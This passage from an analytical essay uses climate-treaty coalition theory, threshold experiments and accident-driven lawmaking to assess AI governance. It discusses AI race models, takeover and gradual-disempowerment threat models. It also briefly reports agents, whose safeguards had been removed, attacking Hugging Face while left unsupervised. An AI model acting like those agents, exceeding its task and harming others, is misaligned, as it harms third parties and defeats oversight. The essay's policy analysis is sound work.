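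UNEP disagrees more fundamentally. It denies that the Paris Agreement has failed, and points to the fall in projected warming since countries signed it. Gardiner replies that much of the fall may have other causes, and that the fair test is whether countries are meeting their temperature goal, which they aren't. But it is hard to say what evidence would count against his theory, because it allows for limited action, which may be a shadow solution, as well as inaction. The theory explains pledges without penalties much better than it explains cheap solar panels. Germany's early spending on solar power may be evidence against it, since most of the benefit went to other countries and to people not yet born.

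### Why no country acts alone

Even if everybody understood the danger, the harm was immediate and no company lobbied, countries would still have a reason to free-ride. Simple algebra shows how strong that reason is.

Suppose there are N countries, and each can supply one unit of restraint or none. A country that supplies a unit loses c, and every country, including that one, gains b, where b < c < Nb. A country that acts alone loses more than it gains because b < c, even though the world as a whole gains from every unit because c < Nb.

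With 100 countries, b at $1 billion and c at $3.5 billion, a country acting alone loses $2.5 billion, although its restraint is worth $100 billion to the world. If all 100 act, each pays $3.5 billion and receives $100 billion, so it gains $96.5 billion. But each would do better still if only the other 99 acted, because it would then receive $99 billion and pay nothing.

Real countries can and do restrain themselves a little. Nordhaus shows that a country acting only in its own interest will price carbon at its own share of the worldwide damage. In a world of ten equal countries, each would set its price at 10% of the globally best level. With actual country sizes, the average is about 12%. Large countries do more because they suffer more of the damage. In the extreme case, b is greater than c for a single country, and it should act whatever the others do. The US government's estimates for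 CFCs put the United States in that position.

### How many will join?

Countries can try to escape the trap by signing a treaty, but no world government can enforce it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Scott Barrett (1994) asked which treaties countries would keep out of self-interest, and found that these can achieve little when many countries share the resource. In the simplest version of the argument, each country first decides whether to join. The members then jointly choose what is best for the group, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

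Suppose k countries have joined. For each unit of restraint, a member loses c and the members together gain kb. Restraint is therefore worthwhile for the group only if kb is at least c, which means k must be at least c/b. In the example c/b is 3.5, so the coalition needs at least four members.

A member will leave the treaty if enough others would remain to carry on, because it saves c and loses only b. It will stay if its departure would leave too few, because the others would then stop as well and it would lose everything the treaty provided. An outsider has no reason to join a group that is already large enough, because it would give up c to gain only b.

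A coalition is stable when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Its size must therefore be the smallest whole number at or above c/b, which is four in this example.

| Members | Each member's net gain ($ billion) | What a member would get by leaving ($ billion) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (restraint doesn't pay) | 0 | A fourth country gains by joining |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | Stable |
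| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | A member leaves |
| 100 | 96.5 | 99 | A member leaves |

With a four-member coalition, the world gains $386 billion of a possible $9,650 billion, or 4%. The 96 outsiders gain $4 billion each without contributing, while the members gain $0.5 billion each.

The coalition grows as restraint becomes more expensive, but the possible gain from cooperating shrinks. If a unit costs $98.5 billion, 99 countries join, because a smaller group would not find it worthwhile. Together they secure $148.5 billion of a possible $150 billion, but even that maximum is small. In *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, Karp and Sakamoto (2018) give the same formula but warn against concluding that cooperation always fails when it matters most. The pattern changes under other assumptions about costs.

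The derivation assumes that all countries are identical, decide once, know the costs and benefits, and join when they are indifferent. There is only one treaty, its members keep their word while they belong to it, and no country pays or punishes another. The derivation also assumes that the remaining members reconsider after someone leaves, and the result depends heavily on this. The four countries stay together only because each believes that the other three would give up without it. If those three would carry on out of principle, the fourth could leave and collect $3 billion instead of $0.5 billion.

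The exact number matters less than the fact that it is small. Under the more realistic assumption that each extra cut in emissions costs more than the last, Nordhaus finds that stable coalitions have two or three members, no matter how many countries there are or how bad the damage is. Harstad's survey of this research, *On International Cooperation* (2024), also gives three as the maximum in the standard model.

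### Why real treaties are bigger

Almost every country has joined the Paris Agreement, but this does little to refute the view that only small coalitions can sustain demanding agreements. Countries set their own targets under Paris, and a treaty that requires little can keep many members. Harstad describes a choice between deep but narrow agreements and broad but shallow ones.

Models in which countries negotiate repeatedly give better reasons for hope. In Karp and Sakamoto's model, countries can abandon a treaty at any time and negotiate a new one. Members of a small, weak treaty soon drop it, since they have little to lose and might be the free-riders next time. After several failures, a large treaty may form by chance and then last, but only if countries have what Karp and Sakamoto call "sober optimism" about what would replace it. If they were confident that another good treaty would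 quickly follow, each would leave in the hope of free-riding on it, whereas with no hope of a good treaty they would keep a mediocre one.

Harstad gives another reason, which depends on how long a treaty lasts. A country that has already built wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so its negotiating partners will press it to accept a stricter limit. Countries that expect a new negotiation soon therefore put off building wind farms, and everyone is worse off. Members will still choose a short treaty if too many countries stay out, because they hope for a larger group next time. A country that stays out may therefore cause the short treaty it dislikes, which gives it a reason to join.

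Small coalitions are therefore not inevitable. But the large treaties Karp and Sakamoto describe require patient governments, and impatience is one reason action comes late.

### Climate clubs

A more direct remedy is to penalize countries that stay out. In the example with 100 countries, a member that leaves the full coalition saves $3.5 billion and loses $1 billion of benefit, so it gains $2.5 billion. Any penalty above $2.5 billion makes leaving a net loss, so all 100 stay.

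Nordhaus proposes a "climate club" whose members agree on a minimum carbon price, for example $25 per ton of CO2, and choose their own ways of reaching it. Members charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. The tariff needn't match the carbon in the goods, because its purpose is to get countries to join. In his modelling, fairly low tariffs are enough to get most countries to join as long as the carbon price is no higher than about $50. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, reports that a 3% tariff gives countries a strong incentive to join at a price of $25.

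A club that is just starting puts little pressure on outsiders, because its tariffs hurt them only through their trade with members. Suppose that in the example each member's tariff costs an outsider $0.05 billion. An outsider facing ten members loses $0.5 billion but saves $2.5 billion by staying out. Once there are more than 50 members, the loss exceeds the saving and everyone else wants to join. Below that number, members leave until only four remain. These figures are invented, but any real club whose power comes from its members' markets has a similar threshold. A few very large economies could pass it together.

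Tariffs also raise prices for the members' own consumers and invite retaliation. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, agrees that a climate treaty must enforce participation, but warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban avoided most of these problems because it covered a narrow group of chemicals. The European Union's levy on the carbon in imported steel, cement and some other goods, which began to apply in January 2026, is milder than a climate club because it charges for the emissions and does not punish a country for staying out. Nordhaus calls his own club an idealised blueprint that will never exist in pure form.

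### A cliff edge that everyone can see

The discussion so far has assumed that each unit of restraint reduces the harm by the same amount. But some dangers have a threshold, with little harm on one side and catastrophe on the other. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, finds that a threshold can remove the incentive to free-ride. If everyone knows where it is, and every other country does only its share of the restraint needed to avoid crossing it, a country that does less than its own share brings the catastrophe on itself. The countries then only have to agree on who does what, and treaties are good at that.

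This works only if the catastrophe would cost far more than avoiding it and countries know where the threshold is. If the threshold could be anywhere in a wide range, one country's restraint only slightly lowers the chance of crossing it. The country again bears the full cost of its restraint for a small share of the benefit.

Economists and biologists have tested this in games that students play for real money. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) had 30 groups of six students play a ten-round game. Each player began with €40 and secretly paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each round. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they faced a stated probability of losing it all. If everyone paid a fair share of €2 a round, the group reached the target and each player went home with €20.

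| Stated chance of losing everything | Average return if nobody pays anything | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Gambling was reasonable for the groups facing a 10% chance of loss, because it paid better on average than saving the fund. The failures at a 90% chance of loss are worrying, because half the groups lost money they could easily have kept.

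Barrett blames those failures on the rule that players couldn't talk to one another. With a treaty, he argues, the six could have agreed to pay €20 each. If one had backed out, the other five could have cut their payments to €16.80 each, for a total of €84. The sixth would then have had to pay the missing €36 or let the fund fail, and could expect to keep only €4 either way. Keeping to the treaty would have left each player with €20, so nobody would have backed out.

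In 2012, Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested his theory in a game where players could announce their intentions. Uncertainty about the size of the catastrophe made little difference, but uncertainty about where the threshold lay caused cooperation to collapse. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then examined how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes to cause that collapse.

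They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15. The required number averaged 150, but the range around it was wider for some groups than for others.

An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return, and avoiding catastrophe is worth €15 to the buyer. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range ten chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. If the range is twenty chips wide, the chip is worth €0.75, so a selfish player won't buy it. Buying is worthwhile for a selfish player only when the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips (€15 divided by €0.95).

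| Chips needed | Value of the last chip in avoiding the loss | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results changed sharply where the theory predicted. The 145-to-155 groups that fell short of certain safety still had at least a 30% chance of escape, while the groups with wider ranges almost always had no chance. Students from the same university kept their promises when doing so was in their interest and mostly broke them when the threshold was very uncertain, so a record of broken pledges may reflect the incentives more than the people.

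Scientists might therefore help by narrowing the uncertainty. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether this works when the information arrives late. They had 240 people in Australia play a version of the ten-round game. Some groups knew from the start that they needed $120. The rest knew only that the target was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups received a warning that narrowed the range.

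| What the group knew | Groups that paid in at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| Narrowed halfway to $84–$156 | 40% |
| Narrowed halfway to $108–$132 | 70% |

The narrower warning clearly raised payments, but with only ten groups of each kind, the rise from 30% to 70% could be luck. Only two of the ten groups given that warning paid in the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although this was only $22 per person. But people were far less selfish than the theory assumes. Groups with no warning paid in about $101 on average, while purely selfish players should have paid about $11. The coalition arithmetic probably underestimates how much people will do for one another, at least in a small group whose members can see every payment.

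The difference between the two kinds of uncertainty is useful for thinking about AI, although the experiments involved a few dollars in a laboratory rather than a treaty between governments. People who warn about AI put most of their effort into persuading others that losing control would be terrible. These experiments suggest that a coalition needs to know roughly where control would be lost, and nobody knows that yet.

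### The banks that left

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance shows how a large coalition of cautious companies can collapse. It began in April 2021 with 43 banks and United Nations support. Members promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set targets for 2030. By 2024 it had more than 140 members, which held about 40% of the world's banking assets.

A bank in this position has a strong incentive to free-ride. If it refuses a loan to an oil company, it loses the income, and the oil company can probably borrow from another lender. The bank's share of the benefit to the climate is tiny. The coalition model would predict a much smaller alliance, unless membership brought other rewards or required very little.

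Both seem to have been true. In 2021 membership pleased customers and investors, and banks expected governments to regulate emissions soon anyway. In a 2024 study, Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez compared members' lending with that of other banks and found no sign that members had cut lending to high-emission industries by more, or that their borrowers had become more likely to set climate targets.

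Then members in the United States came under political and legal pressure. Texas restricted state business with financial firms that it accused of boycotting fossil fuels, and in 2022 a group of mostly Republican state attorneys general began investigating six large banks over their membership. Goldman Sachs left in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. By 7 January 2025, Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan had also left. Canada's largest banks followed that month, and several Japanese banks left by the end of March.

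In April 2025 the remaining members tried to save the alliance by voting to drop the requirement that targets fit the 1.5°C goal. HSBC left in July, and Barclays and UBS left in August. In October the members voted to close the alliance. Many of the banks said they would keep their own climate targets, but Wells Fargo had already abandoned its own in February.

Like the soy traders, the banks left after governments began to penalise membership, which is the reverse of how a climate club works. The American departures are weak evidence that one exit causes another, because the same election could have prompted all six. Barclays is better evidence, because it explained its exit by saying that most of the global banks had left and the alliance no longer had the membership to support the bank's plans.

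## How does AI differ from environmental problems, and do the differences help?

When a bank leaves a climate alliance, it adds a little to global warming. A developer that leaves an AI safety agreement might also add only a little risk, or it might cause a catastrophe by itself. How much the history of climate treaties applies to AI depends partly on which is closer to the truth.

### How many have to take part?

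Barrett (2007), in *Why cooperate?*, sorts shared problems by whose effort decides the outcome. Climate change is an aggregate-effort problem, because warming depends on total emissions. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem. According to *Why we need to focus on global public goods* (Resources), the last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the disease would still exist if health workers hadn't isolated the patient and vaccinated his contacts. Deflecting an asteroid would be a single-best-effort problem. One country could do it for everyone, and would have a strong reason to, since the asteroid would otherwise kill its own people too.

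*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) finds all three types in AI safety. Shared testing standards need wide participation, or developers may move to countries with looser rules. Unsafe development in any country could endanger people worldwide. But a better way of making AI safe only has to be discovered once.

Suppose eight of ten equal polluters stop polluting. Unless the other two expand, 80% of the pollution disappears. Now suppose ten developers are building powerful AI. A careful developer never causes a catastrophe, and each careless one has a fixed chance of causing one. The benefit of persuading eight of them to be careful depends on that chance:

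| Chance that one careless developer causes a catastrophe | Total risk if all ten are careless | Total risk if two are careless | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 2.0% | 79% |
| 10% | 65% | 19% | 71% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 75% | 25% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 99% | 1% |

Reducing AI risk works almost exactly like reducing pollution if each careless developer is only slightly dangerous. But if a careless developer will probably cause a catastrophe, having eight careful ones hardly helps. So people who call AI a weakest-link problem are assuming that each careless developer is very dangerous, and someone who puts the chance of each causing a catastrophe at a few per cent should be much happier with a partial agreement. The calculation overstates the benefit of such an agreement in one respect, because the two careless developers would probably win customers from the eight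 that slowed down.

Under Karnofsky's plan, the eight wouldn't need to persuade the other two, because if they were ahead, they could use safe AI to protect everyone, including people who never joined. That would turn a weakest-link problem into a single-best-effort one. AI Impacts (2016) puts the technical side of alignment in the same category as asteroid defence, and expects governments in charge of AI to seriously attempt it if they aren't racing one another.

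But while nobody objects to deflecting an asteroid, a government might well object to the coalition stopping its AI project, and would have reason to fear any coalition strong enough to do so. AI Impacts treats this part of the problem as one of mutual restraint, another of Barrett's categories, in which countries must refrain from doing something, such as using nuclear weapons. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety research also makes AI more capable, so a coalition that shares its methods may help the careless developers catch up.

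### Few developers and fewer chip makers

The small number of companies involved is a reason for hope. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and they depend on even fewer suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Having few companies involved also helped to phase out CFCs and to reduce deforestation for soy in the Amazon. The theory of stable coalitions is less discouraging for AI too, because a group of three or four would include most of the leading developers but only a tiny fraction of the world's nearly 200 countries.

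Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* points out that AI itself is hard to define and easy to hide, but inspectors can examine hardware much as they examine dangerous chemicals. A rule on chips could therefore restrain a developer that refuses to join any agreement.

Just Security is more pessimistic about motives, arguing that AI companies have the most power to restrict AI but the least interest in doing so, while most governments fear that strict rules would drive the industry abroad. The number of developers may not stay small, either. Once chips and training methods improve, many more organisations will be able to afford to train a model that only the richest companies can train today.

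### Speed, and copies that nobody can recall

The speed of AI development is mostly a reason to doubt that cautious actors will act in time. Governments took 27 years to accept the first credible warning about the climate, and Hubinger's warning about AI covered only the next ten years.

However, AI may be much quicker to stop than pollution. If every coal plant closed tomorrow, the carbon dioxide already emitted would stay in the air for centuries, and the ozone treaty took 11 years to produce a measurable fall in ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica. A developer can halt a training run or switch off a model within hours, as long as it still controls the model. The effect lag of a rule on AI could then be close to zero, giving governments more time to recognise the problem and pass the rule.

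That advantage disappears once a model's weights are public. The weights are a computer file, and no authority can find and delete every copy, whereas even CFCs eventually break down. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, says of technology in general that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent". Copies are also easy to make. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that a human expert needs years of training, while another copy of an AI needs only the computing power to run it.

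Governments would still have some control after a large model's weights are published, because running thousands of copies takes a lot of chips. But a rule passed after publication can only make the model harder to use. If a few copies are enough to cause the danger, the point of no return may be the day somebody publishes or steals the weights, which could be long before anyone sees damage.

### Developers who warn, and who would be among the victims

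Exxon publicly cast doubt on a danger its own scientists had forecast. The heads of several AI companies have done nearly the opposite, which should shorten the recognition lag, but it hasn't stopped them from racing. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said "I think so". Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. These two executives already recognise the danger but lack a way to trust their competitors.

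They also expect to be alive when the danger arrives. An AI catastrophe within a decade would kill or disempower the people who allowed it, so they couldn't leave the harm to later generations. This is one of the better reasons to expect cautious actors to do more about AI than they did about climate change.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even this may not restrain them, and that rivals can end up racing "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". For example, suppose a company knows that its rival will release a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone. If the company holds back, it faces that 20% chance of death and otherwise comes second. If it releases an equally risky system first and the rival gives up, the chance of death is still 20%, but the company otherwise comes first. Its decision therefore depends only on the prize for coming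 first.

The reasoning changes if one company's restraint would lead the other to hold back too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop AI at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a steady rate below that maximum. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Although the firms care only about profit, they race only if the risk is low enough, and if it is high enough they pace themselves without any government telling them to. At risk levels in between, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

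Firms that care only about profit would slow down only if the risk were high. Suppose that racing raises two firms' profits by 20% a year, and that safety research moves at half the maximum speed, so keeping pace with it raises profits by only 10%. If racing carries the same risk every year, the firms do better by both keeping pace with safety research only when that risk exceeds 10%, the growth they would give up. A risk of 10% a year means a more than 60% chance of disaster within a decade. The growth rates are invented, but the example shows how much weaker a company's commercial interest in avoiding disaster can be than everyone else's interest in avoiding it. Executives who value their own lives above profits should stop racing at a lower level of risk.

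### The prize for winning

The first developer of extremely powerful AI might gain a permanent lead over its rivals, whereas no country gains such a lead by emitting the most carbon dioxide. This difference supports those who doubt that cautious actors will act in time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the prospect of such a lead affects safety.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A high μ means skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners. The teams' enmity, e, also runs from 0 to 1. At 0, a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds, and at 1 it minds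 as much as it would mind a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's skill, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those victories are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the cost are equal, at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore

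1 − μ/(en),

or zero if μ is at least as large as en.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses all three formulas, with μ set to 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
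| 10 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 82% | 82% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams usually make disaster more likely, and friendlier relations between teams always make it less likely, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers and joint projects. Extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

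More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's skill. When everyone knows how the teams compare, a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This seems to count against Amodei's plan to let in outside evaluators.

In *Racing to Ruin*, however, openness mostly helps. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that would each stop for good if the other did. If each firm sees immediately when its rival stops, the race ends at a definite point. If they learn of it slowly enough, both may keep going until disaster is certain. Trust also matters, because a firm has little reason to stop if it thinks its rival probably never will. When trust is moderate, faster news can do some harm, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

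The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of information. A company that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, but one that learns its rival has slowed down can slow down too without falling behind. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also finds that a slow pace is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, since a company that cheats can build a large lead before anyone reacts. Ideally, then, evaluators would confirm that a company is keeping its promises while revealing as little as possible about how good its models are.

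### Will there be another round?

The 2013 model has a single race with one winner, but many environmental agreements survive because the same countries deal with each other every year. act65 explains that this can save a fishery, because neighbours can retaliate the next season against a country that overfishes. Overfishing also leaves fewer fish to catch, so cheating becomes less profitable.

Suppose the scores in act65's game were amounts of money. A player who cheats gains 1 this year by taking 4 instead of 3, then loses 1 in every later year because retaliation leaves them with 2 instead of 3. If there is always a 90% chance of another year, the player can expect nine more on average, so cheating loses 9 in total and gains only 1. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of another year is below 50%.

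In the most pessimistic case, the winner of an AI race might permanently prevent retaliation, so the chance of another round could fall sharply just when the prize is greatest. For now, AI companies compete again every few months, and one that breaks a promise this year will face the same rivals, regulators and recruits next year. Agreements are therefore easier to sustain today than they would be just before someone expects to win permanently.

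Like Tegmark, act65 doubts that the prize is real, since the winner may be unable to control what it built. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is against a country's interest, partly because it makes rivals more likely to race. If leaders believed this, they would want to hold back as long as others did, and the problem would mostly be trust. But a false belief in the prize is enough to keep a race going, and nobody can disprove that belief in advance.

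### Weaker measurement and less agreement

Scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the air precisely, but there is no comparable measurement of how close the world is to losing control of AI. Testers can measure what a model can do, and governments can count chips, but they can't yet reliably measure how a model would behave once it was capable enough to get away with behaving badly.

Experts also disagree far more about AI than climate scientists do about the cause of global warming. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing frontier AI. Other researchers consider the danger almost imaginary. When a fishery collapses, everyone at least sees the same evidence. The disagreement about AI favours those who doubt that cautious actors will act in time,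 since players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments rarely cooperated well enough when they didn't know where the threshold was.

### Where the climate comparison fits best

People disagree partly because they have different AI risks in mind. Bostrom distinguishes two ways ordinary incentives could lead people to devastate civilisation. In a "safe first strike", a few powerful actors can each do enormous damage and have a reason to do it. His example is a Cold War in which each side could easily find and destroy the other's nuclear submarines. Whoever attacked first would have survived, so fear alone could have started a war. In "worse global warming", many people each do a little damage that adds up to a disaster. His example is a climate so sensitive that the same emissions warm the planet by 15 or 20°C.

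A race to build superintelligent AI belongs mainly to the first type. Bostrom describes a hypothetical case in which Manhattan Project scientists calculate a 1% chance that the first nuclear test will ignite the atmosphere, and would need ten years to be sure. They might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Hitler would. act65 adds that nuclear rivals could retaliate after an attack, but a country that lost the race to build a controllable superintelligence might have no way to do so.

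The second type includes slower AI risks, which resemble climate change much more closely. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost jobs gradually weaken a society's institutions. A modest shock can then cause an irreversible collapse. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* similarly compares AI to the spreading disruption of a nuclear winter rather than to a nuclear attack.

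Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that doesn't need a shock. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore need people as workers and customers, which is a large part of why the economy produces things people want, such as coffee and houses. If AI did the work, much less of the money would go to workers, and what they wanted would have less influence on what the economy produces. Governments that taxed AI profits instead of wages would depend less on their citizens, like Bregman's oil-rich rulers.

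Each step makes sense to whoever takes it. As in Critch's story, a company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't. A student sees no point in spending years on a skill that AI is about to master. The companies that gain from automation can spend some of their profit on lobbying for more of it. National income may grow quickly throughout, so the usual statistics would show a boom. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with people unable to afford food or land, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. Making each AI obey its owner wouldn't be enough, because the owners would still be competing.

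*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that both accounts assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. The objection is somewhat persuasive against Kasirzadeh's scenario, because a society close to collapse might stop building data centres. It is less persuasive against Kulveit and colleagues, who describe an economy that can thrive without serving people.

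The cautious-coalition argument is of limited use against these slow risks. A coalition of frontier developers could stop one reckless project, but it couldn't easily stop millions of businesses from replacing staff with software that works as intended. Partial efforts would help more than they do against a single reckless developer, and there would be more time. But gradual disempowerment is worse than climate change in one respect, because people may lose the economic and political influence they need to respond before they notice the damage. Carbon dioxide doesn't reduce anyone's political influence, so people who notice climate damage late can still demand action.

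### The sceptics' case

*Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison makes AI risk look more credible than it is. Scientists measure warming, but the paper calls the expectation of AGI in the near future "baseless" and says that any rational estimate of the chance of an AI apocalypse should be "minuscule".

Hattiangadi and colleagues mainly criticize a paper by Alan Chan and others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Chan and colleagues predict that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028, and that superhuman AI will soon follow. Hattiangadi and colleagues reply that progress could stall for lack of hardware, data or some discovery about how minds work. They argue that nobody can give a precise roadmap to AGI, and that if people don't know how to build a machine more intelligent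 than themselves, there is little reason to think that their machines will know how to do so.

They also object to reports that OpenAI's agents "went rogue" in July 2026, when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In their view, the agents had no intentions and were just completing a task in a way their designers hadn't meant. OpenAI had trained them to be persistent, removed many of their safeguards and left them running for weeks without enough supervision, so OpenAI was responsible.

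The sceptics are right that the evidence on climate change is far better, and that bottlenecks could delay AI. These are reasons to be uncertain about when AGI will arrive, but they don't justify near-certainty that it won't arrive soon. The lack of a roadmap is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Human intelligence evolved without anyone understanding how to build it, and programmers have long written chess programs that can beat them. Developers train AI systems because they don't know how to program the abilities they want directly.

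Their account of the Hugging Face attack may well be fairer than the headlines, but it's hardly reassuring. Software can do damage without intent, and as they tell it, a leading developer removed safeguards and then failed to watch what happened. Carelessness of that kind makes a weakest-link problem dangerous. Their argument also mostly doesn't apply to the slow risks, since Kasirzadeh's scenario begins with harms that AI already causes and doesn't depend on a sudden leap to AGI.

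The two sides agree more than their estimates suggest. Hattiangadi and colleagues expect AI to use 3% of the world's energy by 2030, with fossil fuels meeting most of the extra demand, and they regard the companies' reckless expansion as the real threat. A government that believed them would still have a reason to slow the AI race, though it would probably begin with the data centres' power supply rather than the models' capabilities.

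## Do accidents and near misses bring action in time?

The cautious-coalition argument depends on events like the Hugging Face attack. Its first premise is that the danger becomes visible to people who could act on it, ideally through an accident that hurts nobody. Many environmental accidents have made a danger visible, so we can check whether laws followed and how quickly.

### What a focusing event does

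In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis that pushes a problem onto the government's agenda. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster*, studied the political results of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that Birkland's definition is narrower than Kingdon's. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, and it must do harm, or reveal possible future harm, that is concentrated in a particular place or group. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at about the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which will hold people's attention.

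While an event has people's attention, campaigners have a short time to offer their preferred law as the remedy. Their opponents only have to delay it until the alarm fades and people start to consider the law's costs. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, says that events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but don't create policy by themselves. In earlier work he looked for their effects over a two-year period, though he allows that some fade much sooner.

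Slow environmental harms rarely produce a focusing event, a sudden shock that draws attention to a problem. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even COVID-19 was a poor fit for the term, because experts had expected a pandemic and it unfolded over months and across the whole world.

### Did the accident cause the law?

On 18 March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* hit a reef off Cornwall carrying roughly 119,000 tonnes of crude oil, which fouled beaches in England and France. The British government bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil. The ship flew the Liberian flag and lay in international waters, so it was unclear whether Britain had the right to bomb it or could make the owners pay. In 1969 governments agreed on one treaty that let coastal states intervene against foreign ships that threatened to pollute their coasts with oil, and another that made shipowners liable for spills. An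 older treaty covered only oil that crews discharged on purpose, so the accident probably caused the new ones.

Both treaties came into force in 1975, eight years after the wreck, and neither required safer tankers. In 1973, governments agreed on a broader treaty to prevent pollution from ships, but it took effect only in 1983, after several more large spills.

The Cuyahoga River in Cleveland, Ohio, caught fire on 22 June 1969. Firefighters put out the burning oil and debris in about half an hour, and the fire did around $50,000 in damage. The river had burned about a dozen times since 1868, and a fire in 1952 had done far more damage. But *Time* magazine wrote about the river that August, with a photograph of the 1952 fire, and the river became a national symbol of pollution. People often credit the 1969 fire with the creation of the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1970 and the Clean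 Water Act of 1972.

The timing suggests that the fire played a smaller role, helping a campaign that was already succeeding. Cleveland's voters had approved $100 million to clean up the river in November 1968, seven months before the fire. A Senate bill that led to the main environmental law of 1970 was introduced in February 1969, soon after a much larger accident, an oil spill off Santa Barbara, California.

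The *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska in March 1989 came after Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, and DeLeo and colleagues credit the accident with ending the deadlock. Birkland thinks television helped, because viewers across the country saw oil-covered wildlife in a famous wilderness almost as it happened. The Antarctic ozone hole also appeared while governments were working on a treaty.

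| Accident | Main law or treaty that followed | Time from accident to agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Torrey Canyon*, 1967 | Liability treaty, 1969 | 32 months |
| Cuyahoga River fire, 1969 | Clean Water Act, 1972 | 40 months |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | 17 months |

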